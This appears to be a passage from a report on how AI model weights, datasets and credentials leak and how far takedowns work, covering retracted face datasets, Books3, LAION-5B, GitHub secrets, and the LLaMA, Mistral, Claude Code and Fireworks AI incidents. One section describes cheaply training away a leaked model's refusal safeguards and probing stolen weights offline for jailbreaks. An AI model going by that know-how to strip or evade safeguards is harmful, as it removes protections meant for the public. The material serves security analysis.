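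It also makes a more important assumption, that holders leak independently of each other. If the only danger is a flaw in the storage software that all 100 holders use, and the chance of someone exploiting it is 0.1 per cent a year, then the chance of a leak is 0.1 per cent a year however many holders there are. The formula gives 9.5 per cent, which is far too high. In practice an owner faces both independent and shared risks. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of leaking independently, and there is a 5 per cent annual chance that outsiders break into the central store, cutting the holders from 100 to 10 reduces the total yearly risk from 14 per cent to 6 per cent, but further cuts can never bring it below 5 per cent. The risk may also change over time, for example when a company announces redundancies and many employees become resentful at once.

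### Grimes's attempt to estimate the rate

The formula is of little practical use without a value for p. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate one from real secrets. He wanted to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, and asked how long so many people could have kept quiet. He assumed that any one participant could expose the secret, deliberately or by mistake, and used three cases that had come to light:

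| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. He then used the lowest value, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure. For a faked moon landing, he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, and found that the chance of exposure would pass 95 per cent in less than four years.

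Grimes's paper mistakenly applied a formula for a constant rate of leaks to groups that shrink as their members die, and some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction*. His main results did not change because they assumed a group of constant size.

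The estimates of p are a more serious problem. Another commenter in the same discussion, mjrobbins, objected that one of the three values was more than 50 times as large as the others, and that nobody could derive a general figure from so little data. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a reasonable defence of Grimes's conclusion about very large conspiracies, but it does not help someone who needs the actual rate.

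Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out that Grimes used only secrets that had come out, since nobody can count the ones that were kept. This tends to make p too high, as Grimes acknowledged it might. Hagen also criticised him for counting whole workforces when far fewer people may have known the secret, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, Grimes's method would give a value 100 times as large. Three cases are too few to tell which error is bigger.

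Hagen also discussed the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, revealed PRISM but had not conspired to hide it. Hagen replied that these people at least worked inside the institutions concerned. For anyone guarding a file, access matters more than involvement in a conspiracy, because everyone who can reach the file is a possible source of a leak.

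Grimes's values are too far apart to help an AI developer. For 1,000 holders over five years, the many-holders formula gives a 2 per cent chance of a leak with his lowest value and 71 per cent with his highest. The values also measure how likely people are to expose wrongdoing, which an employee can do by talking to a newspaper without copying any files. Someone who sells the weights to a competitor may not want to expose anything. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still treats leaks as independent events whose likelihood does not depend on what has happened before.

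The formula is still useful for comparing arrangements, such as 100 holders with ten. It doesn't imply that every secret gets out. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent, ten holders have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a file secret for five years. Ross argues that this kind of reasoning can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

### One working path and many chances to interrupt

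A common saying in computer security is that an attacker has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. This is true when the attacker can choose among several ways in. If a developer guards its main server well but leaves a backup unprotected, the attacker will take the backup.

An outsider usually has to complete several steps in a row to steal model weights. The attacker may need to enter the network, take over a suitable account, find the weights, gather them in one place and send them out. Suppose the defender has a 40 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of these five steps. The attacker's chance of completing all five is then 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so the defender usually stops the attack despite being more likely to miss it than catch it at any single step.

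A patient attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts with the same odds would give a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. But a failed attempt may show the defender which weakness to repair and so make later attempts harder. The steps within an attempt are not independent either. An attacker who switches off the system's logs early on is harder to detect at every later stage, so the true chance of success may be much higher than 8 per cent.

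Insiders have fewer steps to complete. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights may only need to copy them and get them out of the building. If the defender has the same 40 per cent chance of catching her at each step, she would succeed 36 per cent of the time. Her first step may also look like her normal work, which would make it harder to notice.

The defender also has to stop the transfer before it finishes. Sending Kimi K3 at one gigabit per second takes three and a half hours, which is long enough for someone on duty to cut the connection. If the alarm goes off at midnight and nobody reads it until morning, the thief will already have the file, though the alarm may still help identify them.

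## Measurements: what happens to datasets and credentials after they are withdrawn

An owner who finds copies of a file online can ask websites to remove them. Researchers have measured how well this works for datasets that their creators published and later withdrew, and for credentials (passwords and keys that let people and programs into a system) that programmers published by mistake. The results bear on the third claim, that nobody can recall a copy that has spread. They are weaker evidence about a file that a single thief has taken, because a dataset that spent years on a public website had far more chances to spread.

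### Face datasets after their retraction

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan followed three image collections that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise people. The oldest, Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007), contains faces from Yahoo News articles. Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it held about 10 million images of 100,000 people, supposedly celebrities, though some were ordinary people who had to maintain an online presence. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, came from surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus and was created to test programs that follow people from one camera to the next.

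The people in the Microsoft and Duke datasets had not agreed to appear in them, and journalists and researchers reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both. The creators took both down in April 2019, but Labeled Faces in the Wild stayed online.

To trace what happened next, Peng and colleagues first listed the datasets and models that other people had made from each collection. They then used Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, to find every paper that cited an original or one of its better-known derivatives. This gave them 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Many papers cite a dataset without using it, so Peng read a fifth of the papers in each of the first two groups and 400 from the third, and recorded which dataset, if any, each had used. He could not tell exactly what 42 of them had used.

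Sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the retractions, used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Scaling up from the one-fifth sample gives roughly 365 and 270 uses. The true numbers are probably higher, because the list of derivatives was incomplete.

Few of these researchers had used the original files. All but one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC involved a derived dataset, and 63 involved the same one, DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of images of individual people cropped from the video. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a pretrained model, which is an already trained model that others can download and adapt. A researcher who downloads a face-recognition model doesn't need the photographs it was trained on, so she can keep using the model after they are removed.

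Peng and colleagues also looked for remaining copies. They found none of the original DukeMTMC, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. The original MS-Celeb-1M was available from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers, and from the Internet Archive. Five derived datasets also contained its images, and 20 GitHub repositories contained models trained on it.

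Some of the continued use came from researchers concerned about such datasets. To inform the debate about data collection, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M in its experiments. A group at Imperial College London had offered this version for a 2019 competition. Other researchers used MS-Celeb-1M to build datasets for testing whether face recognition is fair to different ethnic groups.

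The count doesn't show how many researchers knowingly ignored a retraction. Some papers published in 2020 must have been started before April 2019, and some authors may not have heard about the retractions, which the owners did little to publicise. Microsoft said only that it had taken the dataset down "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the university's student newspaper, but the dataset's own page simply disappeared. Neither owner asked people to stop using the data. Microsoft's licence had forbidden anyone to redistribute the dataset or its derivatives, but it went offline with the website, so later users would have had trouble finding out about the ban.

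The count also cannot measure how much use the retractions prevented, because nobody knows how many papers would otherwise have used the data. Only one of the 73 uses involved the original DukeMTMC, but the takedown may not be the reason, since derived versions were in common use before then.

### Books3

Microsoft and Duke withdrew data they had published themselves, but the authors and publishers whose work made up Books3 had never agreed to its release. The programmer Shawn Presser published the collection in 2020, with the text of almost 200,000 books from Bibliotik, an unauthorised book-sharing site. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, then included it in the Pile, a free dataset of more than 800 GB for training language models. Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model.

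In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, asked The Eye to remove the Books3 dataset from its website. The Eye complied, and Hugging Face later disabled its own page for the dataset. Copies continued to circulate through torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another. No single website has to hold the file, so the Rights Alliance could not end the sharing with a request to one host.

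By then, Books3 had been public for almost three years. Developers who had trained on it kept their models, and deleting the dataset would not remove what a model had learned, including any passages it had memorised. After the takedown, newcomers could no longer get the books from the usual link. People who wanted to comply had alternatives. One Hugging Face user published a version of the Pile without Books3 and other copyrighted parts, and in 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, built from public-domain and openly licensed text.

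### LAION-5B and its cleaned re-release

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in March 2022, was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Anyone who wanted to train a model on it had to download the images from those addresses. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) had examined an earlier, smaller list, LAION-400M, and found pornography and degrading stereotypes. But it argued that withdrawing a dataset after such an audit was often a step backwards, because the data would remain in circulation while researchers lost the chance to study it openly.

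In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to images, contained more than 3,000 links that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took LAION-5B and a similar list, LAION-400M, offline, but it could not delete the copies of LAION-5B that people had downloaded over the previous 21 months. Thiel warned that anyone who had also downloaded the linked images probably possessed thousands of illegal ones.

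An advantage of distributing links rather than files is that when a website removes an image, its link stops working in every copy of the list, including copies that LAION doesn't know about. Child-protection organisations continually ask websites to remove child abuse images, so many of the links to them had probably stopped working already. Removal does not affect copies of the images that people had already saved.

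LAION published a cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its entries with lists of known illegal material from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. People who still had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete whatever LAION had removed. LAION had also dropped many harmless links, so the comparison would not reveal which ones were illegal.

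The re-release gave new users a better dataset and existing users a way to clean theirs, but LAION could not make anyone use it. The comparison also caught only material that the child-protection organisations already knew about. The re-release did not change models already trained on the old list. Stability AI and its partners had trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but other users still offer the same weights there.

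### Passwords and keys in public code

Programs often need a key to use an online service, such as a payment system or cloud storage, and programmers sometimes publish code with the key written in it. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, made the first large count of these published keys. For almost six months in 2017 and 2018, they searched newly uploaded files on GitHub for strings in the distinctive formats of 15 types of service key and four types of cryptographic key. They also searched a snapshot of older repositories. In total, they found about 200,000 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. For ethical reasons they never tried to use the keys, but they examined a sample of 240 by hand and estimated that 89 per cent were sensitive.

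Meli and colleagues then checked how long newly found secrets stayed on GitHub. Programmers removed about 6 per cent within an hour, 12 per cent within a day and 19 per cent within 16 days, which left 81 per cent in place. Thieves may have found even the removed secrets first, because in a separate test a newly uploaded string appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds.

Deleting a key from the current version of a file also doesn't remove it completely, because Git, the software GitHub runs on, keeps a history of every version. The owner has to rewrite that history too. Meli and colleagues checked the repositories whose owners had deleted a secret but kept the project. None of the owners had rewritten the history, so anyone could still read the keys in the older versions.

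GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the newest large count, 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion commits, or saved changes. Some of its detectors look for the known formats of particular services, and others use machine learning to judge whether an arbitrary string is a password. Another program removes likely false alarms.

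GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing secrets, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the company's count for the previous year was not a census. The count depended on what the detectors covered and how they treated duplicates, and a detected secret may no longer work. GitGuardian first reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but revised this to about 21 million after applying an improved filter to its old data. The 34 per cent growth it reports for 2025 is measured from the revised figure and would be about 20 per cent if measured from the original.

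GitGuardian retested leaked keys that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and more than 64 per cent in January 2026, so owners who had not replaced a key after three years seldom did so in the fourth. GitGuardian attributes this to the effort of replacing a key, which may be built into several programs that will stop working when it changes. It also analysed data that attackers had collected from 6,943 computers, and found that each working key appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

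In the academic study *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites, as browsers loaded them in September 2025, for keys to 14 services. Of about 2 million strings that looked like keys, 1,748 worked when tested with a harmless request to the service. The great majority of the failures came from a loose search pattern for GitHub keys, which also matched ordinary tracking codes. But only 283 of the 1,515 apparent Amazon cloud keys worked, and Demir and colleagues explain most failures of this sort as genuine keys that their owners had already cancelled or replaced. This suggests that many owners do cancel or replace exposed keys, even though GitGuardian found that most keys from 2022 still worked.

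The working keys had been visible for an average of 12 months. This average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because Demir and colleagues traced back only the keys that still worked in September 2025. A key cancelled after a day was unlikely to be among them. They also wrote to 2,435 affected organisations, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. Owners can evidently respond quickly when told of a leak, though even a correctly addressed email may go unread.

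### Why an owner can replace a key but not data

A key is useful only while a service accepts it. Its owner can cancel it and issue another, which makes every copy of the old key useless, including copies the owner will never find. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) recounts that GitHub leaked one of its own private keys in a public repository. The key identified GitHub's servers, and the company replaced it to prevent abuse.

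Another organisation can sometimes revoke a leaked credential even if the owner does nothing. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and found that some belonged to certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and received replies from fewer than 10 per cent. It then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and they revoked all the affected ones.

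No authority can revoke a photograph, a medical record or a set of model weights as it can a credential. A computer will display the photograph or run the weights without checking whether the copy is still valid. The owner of a dataset can publish a better version, as LAION did, but the old one will still work.

Demir and colleagues describe a 2016 breach at Uber in which attackers found an Amazon cloud key in code on GitHub and used it to obtain the private data of 57 million people. Uber could replace the key to prevent further use, but it could not replace its customers' names and telephone numbers. A quick response therefore matters even when a leaked key can be replaced, because a thief may need only a few minutes to copy data that nobody can make secret again.

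Replacing a key also doesn't help when a thief has copied both the key and the encrypted file it opens. The owner can encrypt the original again with a new key, but the old key still opens the thief's copy.

### How far takedowns work

Takedowns cannot destroy every copy of a file, but they can make it much harder to find. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) looked for the source files of 25 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the paper-sharing site arXiv. None could be downloaded. Some of the material survived, but only on the computers of people who had saved it before the withdrawal. The takedown of the DukeMTMC dataset had a similar effect, and Peng and colleagues found three Reddit posts from people asking where they could still get it.

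Copies can also disappear through neglect. Peng and colleagues could not find three of the 38 datasets they looked for, and found two others only in a web archive. Many leaked files may never spread. Only 0.11 per cent of the leaking repositories that Meli and colleagues examined had been forked (copied with GitHub's own tool), compared with 47.5 per cent of a random group of repositories. However, a thief who wants a key would be unlikely to fork the whole project, and could copy the key without leaving a fork on record.

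There is weak evidence that use of a withdrawn dataset declines with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, whereas Peng and colleagues had earlier found 21 repositories with models trained on it. But the later search relied on the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed projects that used the common abbreviation "ms1m" or included a pretrained model without saying where it came from. The 2023 paper also states that MS-Celeb-1M was no longer publicly available, although Peng and colleagues had found it on Academic Torrents.

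A clearer retraction might persuade more people to stop using a withdrawn dataset. The creators of Tiny Images, a dataset with offensive labels, asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. The dataset directory Papers with Code displayed a warning that it "has been retracted and should not be used". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows this warning as an example and notes that there is still no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Many creators withdraw datasets without giving a reason or any instructions.

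Science journals do have such procedures, but their experience suggests that notices help less than one might hope. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) followed a random sample of 400 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index contained 397 and marked 392 as retracted, yet 53 per cent of the sample received at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Most of these papers had few late citations, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210. The study's check of how the citing works used the papers did not meet its own standard of reliability, so some of the citations may have been critical.

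Retracted papers also enter the data that developers use to train AI. The same work searched peS2o, a large collection of academic papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that about a third were there. Journals normally leave retracted papers online with a label, so this is not evidence of a failed takedown, but it does show that the label may not reach the people who assemble a training set. The creator of a withdrawn dataset has the same difficulty reaching people who hold copies.

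All these counts cover only public acts, such as publishing a paper, uploading code or posting a file on a website. A company that trains a product on a retracted dataset does not have to tell anyone, and Peng and colleagues did not try to measure use outside published research. The counts also do not distinguish researchers who deleted Tiny Images, as its creators asked, from those who quietly kept a copy. The share of holders who comply is therefore unknown, and there could be many times more private copies than public ones.

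A private copy may be discovered only when someone has the power to demand evidence. In June 2025, US judge William Alsup wrote in a ruling that a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, more than two years before The Eye removed it. Searching public websites would not have revealed that copy, which became publicly known because a group of authors sued the company.

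## Incident reports: how model weights, code and data have got out

The face datasets and Books3 spread from websites where someone had deliberately published them. Files that their owners meant to keep private have got out in other ways. Two AI developers gave model weights to outsiders, and copies then became public. Another developer published its source code by mistake, and intruders broke into several companies' systems. Reports of these incidents show fairly well what happened to particular files and how much the owners could undo, but they are a poor guide to how often files get out.

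### Weights given to outside recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It reported that the second-smallest model outperformed GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2020, on most tests. Meta published a paper describing the models but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. It later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. It is unclear how many it had approved when the weights leaked.

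The weights stayed within this group for about a week. On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of them. At two bytes per weight, the four models totalled about 235 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about half an hour. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop.

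Meta sent takedown notices, and one led GitHub to remove a program for downloading LLaMA's weights. Shawn Presser, who wrote it, had earlier published Books3. The removal made the weights slightly harder to find, but people could still get them from the torrent. Researchers who wanted to respect Meta's licence published only the differences between LLaMA's weights and those of their own improved versions. Anyone with the original weights could add the differences to get the improved model. This was meant to limit the improved models to people Meta had approved, but people with a leaked copy could now do the same.

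In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. The leak is therefore weak evidence of what a company would lose if it depended on keeping its weights secret. It is better evidence that takedowns can't recall weights that have become popular. It also suggests that approving recipients one by one gives weak protection. If Meta had approved 1,000 people by the time of the leak, one leak in a week would correspond to a risk of about 5 per cent per recipient per year, 50 times the illustrative rate in the earlier table of holders. However, a single event can't establish a rate, and LLaMA is used for this calculation only because it leaked.

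The French company Mistral AI had a similar leak, though it had given its model to far fewer recipients. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed model of 70 billion weights on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said it was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 and given to a few selected customers.

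Mensch suggested, apparently as a joke, that the person who posted the model might consider crediting Mistral. He didn't demand that Hugging Face remove it. Other users converted the compressed weights into a format that was easier to train further, although this could not restore the precision lost in compression. Mistral soon had better models to sell, so it had less to gain from fighting over copies of an old one. A developer that had withheld a model because it was dangerous could not have treated a leak so lightly.

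Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked. A watermark can help an owner identify which recipient leaked a copy, and may discourage future leaks, but it doesn't stop people from using the copies already in circulation.

### What a holder of leaked weights can do

Someone who runs leaked weights on their own hardware is beyond the developer's control. They can pass the weights on, compress them, combine them with other models or train them further. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into one that followed instructions.

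Further training can also remove safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet usually runs separate programs that check requests and answers, and also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. The separate programs stay on the company's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights avoids them. The refusal training is stored in the weights, and whoever holds them can undo it with more training. Unlike the first LLaMA, the chat versions of Llama 2 were trained to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid that training for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. Afterwards the largest version refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests.

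A holder can also search the weights for weaknesses by trying millions of inputs unnoticed, then test the successful ones on the developer's public service. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix its own copy but can't send the fix to unknown holders, who may prefer the flawed version anyway.

A stolen key to a model on the developer's servers gives a thief much less than a copy of the weights. In 2025 an xAI employee published such a key on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), it gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from Elon Musk's other companies. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found it in those two months could have queried the models, but could not have downloaded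 the weights through ordinary queries. xAI could end their access by cancelling the key, but they would still have kept the answers, which might have contained confidential information.

### Source code published by mistake

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for having AI models write and edit software on a customer's computer. Anthropic distributes it in a form that computers can run but people find hard to read. On 31 March 2026, the company accidentally included a file in a release that let anyone reconstruct the original source code, about 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake caused by human error and said the file had exposed no customer data or credentials. The release did not contain the weights of Anthropic's models.

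The code was supposed to stay inside the company, but the mistake gave it to anyone who downloaded the new version. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty release, which stopped new downloads from the official source but left the copies online.

Anthropic then sent GitHub a notice under American copyright law, which gives websites a strong incentive to remove material promptly when its owner complains. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, far more than Anthropic had intended. The repository named in the notice was one of a large group of forks connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code page, and many of these contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic withdrew most of its claim, keeping it only for one repository and 96 forks, about 1 per cent of the repositories that GitHub had disabled.

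The narrower claim did not cover rewrites of the program in other languages. Within days of the leak, programmers had produced versions in Python and Rust using AI tools, which have made such rewriting much faster. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so whether a rewrite infringes depends on how closely it follows the original. An owner cannot find a version in another language by searching for identical passages, and may need a court to decide whether it is unlawful. The owner of leaked source code may therefore remove every exact copy it can find and still be unable to stop others from using what they learned.

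It is hard to tell how much the leak harmed Anthropic. Competitors could read how the program worked and find unannounced features. But they did not get the models the program relies on, and the code will become outdated as Anthropic changes the program. Customers also still had reason to pay for the official version.

### Intrusions

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies, including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and the coding company Cursor. In November 2026 it had more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Customers give Fireworks data so that it can adapt or run a model for them, so its computers hold artefacts that belong to many other organisations.

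Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026. The company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and, according to the technology reporter 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, published its first notice on 9 October. By then it had confirmed only that the intruders had reached secrets, such as keys, belonging to a small number of customers. Fireworks had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*.

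Fireworks gave a different account a month later, in an updated notice on 9 November. It said its investigation had found that customers' account and billing information had been affected, as had "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. It also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October, in which someone reached its development machines at an outside cloud provider. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

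News reports differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal explicitly links the datasets and incomplete models to the early October intrusion. The Russian business magazine Инк includes model weights and datasets in an account that begins with the cloud provider's security problem on 23 October and doesn't mention the earlier intrusion. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets after describing the second intrusion but doesn't clearly link them to it. 杨 gives a single list of exposed material for both intrusions.

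The experience of Uber, another customer, supports the earlier date, at least for data. da Costa, in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, citing Reuters, reports that Fireworks alerted Uber on 9 October. By 13 October, 11 days before the second intrusion, Uber had determined that someone had accessed personal information, so the first intrusion must have reached at least one customer's stored data. It may not have reached weights. But Claims Journal is the only one of these reports to distinguish clearly what the two investigations found, and the early-October intrusion is the most likely source of the exposed weights. The second intrusion may have exposed more, since Fireworks said it led to "additional customer data impact".

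What the intruders took is also uncertain. "Incomplete models" could mean snapshots from unfinished training, which may work quite well, or fragments of files, which may be useless without the rest. Since Fireworks mainly runs openly released models, the weights probably belonged to versions that customers were adapting. Greig writes that the intruders stole AI-related data, but Bloomberg quotes Fireworks as saying only that the breach "impacted" the data. None of these reports mentions the weights appearing in public.

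The intruders may not have been after weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. The victim pays for the computing, and Greig cites cases in which Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Such criminals want working keys, which they can sell immediately. They may have no use for half-finished weights, or may keep them in case a buyer appears.

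Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, isolated affected systems and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These measures could not retrieve data that the intruders had already copied. According to 杨, Fireworks had seen no further successful intrusions into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

Fireworks' customers could do little more. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks on 3 November, ten days after the second intrusion, and deleted the files it had stored there, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Notion first believed that the incident affected only artificial test data, but by 8 November it had confirmed that the intruders had obtained real conversations between its customers and its AI. The leak affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces. Most of the records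 lacked authors' names, but they contained whatever people had typed, possibly including passwords.

Uber's drivers had even less control, because many of them had probably never heard of Fireworks. Инк reports that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers about the theft of personal data, including names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Uber offered them credit monitoring, which may help them spot fraud but does not delete copies of the stolen data.

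A few months earlier, in July 2026, an intruder also accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing and illustrating stories, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The files shared by torrent also included the weights of its image generator. Hobbyists soon ran the generator on their own computers and blended its weights into new models. Even if NovelAI secured its repositories, it could not find every copy of the weights or every model made from them.

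### One or two leaks, and no confirmed thefts

In 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, as irreversibly leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. These findings are compatible because weights can leak without being stolen. Meta allowed approved researchers to hold LLaMA's weights, and Mistral allowed a customer to hold its model. If those recipients shared the weights, they broke the conditions of their access without having to steal anything.

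The known cases also differ in how capable the models were:

| Case | What got out | Was it a theft? | Was it one of the most capable models of its time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and complete weights | Yes | No, it was a specialised image generator |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Probably not, if an approved recipient shared them | Yes, though OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks later |
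| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | No, by Mistral's account | Arguably |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Datasets and incomplete weights | Yes, if the intruders copied them | Nothing in the reports suggests so |

LLaMA and the Mistral model are the obvious candidates for RAND's count, but nobody has publicly identified the person who first posted LLaMA. If that person took the files from an approved researcher's computer without permission, LLaMA would be a theft too. Meta can't recall the copies either way, but the distinction matters to anyone choosing defences. A developer can prevent a leak like LLaMA's by not handing out weights, but to prevent a theft, it has to defend its own systems.

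NovelAI's case is harder to reconcile with a count of no confirmed thefts. It may fall outside the count because the company's announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights, or because the *International AI Safety Report* focuses on general-purpose AI. Either way, "no confirmed public case" is too strong if applied to every kind of model.

The Fireworks breach is the most important addition since December 2025, leaving aside employees prosecuted for taking their employers' files. The company has acknowledged that intruders reached customers' weights, but not that they took a complete, working model. There is still no publicly confirmed theft of the full weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer has never released its weights). A careful count would therefore include Fireworks as a probable theft of some weights and keep the number of leading models at one or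 two.

### Which incidents become public

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because people posted the weights where anyone could download them. If a customer had quietly copied Mistral's weights onto a private computer, the security breach would have been just as serious, but nobody outside would have heard about it. A list of known incidents therefore underrepresents thefts by people who wanted an advantage rather than attention.

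The law also affects which incidents become public. Da Costa reported that at least 7,870 drivers had been affected in three American states, based on notices that Uber had filed with state authorities. Companies have to send such notices when they lose certain kinds of personal information. The theft of model weights alone would not give a developer the same reason to notify thousands of people, and the developer might prefer that investors and competitors never found out. Some newer AI laws require developers to report serious security incidents to a regulator, but these reports need not become public.

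Even honest early reports can be wrong. A list of AI security incidents compiled from Fireworks' public notice between 9 October and 9 November 2026 would have recorded that the intruders had reached no datasets or models. Uber had known otherwise since 13 October, almost four weeks before Fireworks updated its public account. Notion first believed that only test data was involved, but changed its view in less than a week. Investigators have to reconstruct what an intruder did from logs, and "no evidence of access" may mean only that they have not finished looking. A company's statement that it has found no theft becomes stronger evidence over time if someone keeps investigating and the logs are good enough.

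Incident reports also leave out the people who kept a secret. The Mistral case shows that a small group of selected business customers can leak a model, but journalists had no reason to report on the customers who received it and didn't leak it. Without knowing how many there were, an owner thinking of sharing weights with five companies cannot use the case to estimate the risk per recipient.

### Why most closed models have never appeared in public

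The weights of most closed models have not leaked publicly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no verified copy of its weights was circulating three and a half years later. The same is true of the leading closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. Many people wanted these weights, and anyone who posted them would have become famous in the field.

A rough calculation helps show how much this record proves. If three developers each had 100 holders (people who could copy the weights) for three years, that would make 900 holder-years. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights publicly, the chance of no leak at all would be 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500, so a rate that high would be very hard to believe. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of no leak would be 41 per cent, and the record would not be surprising. If each developer instead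 had 1,000 holders, even 0.1 per cent would be too high. The real numbers of holders are not public, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently. But the record suggests that either few people can copy these weights or those who can very rarely publish them.

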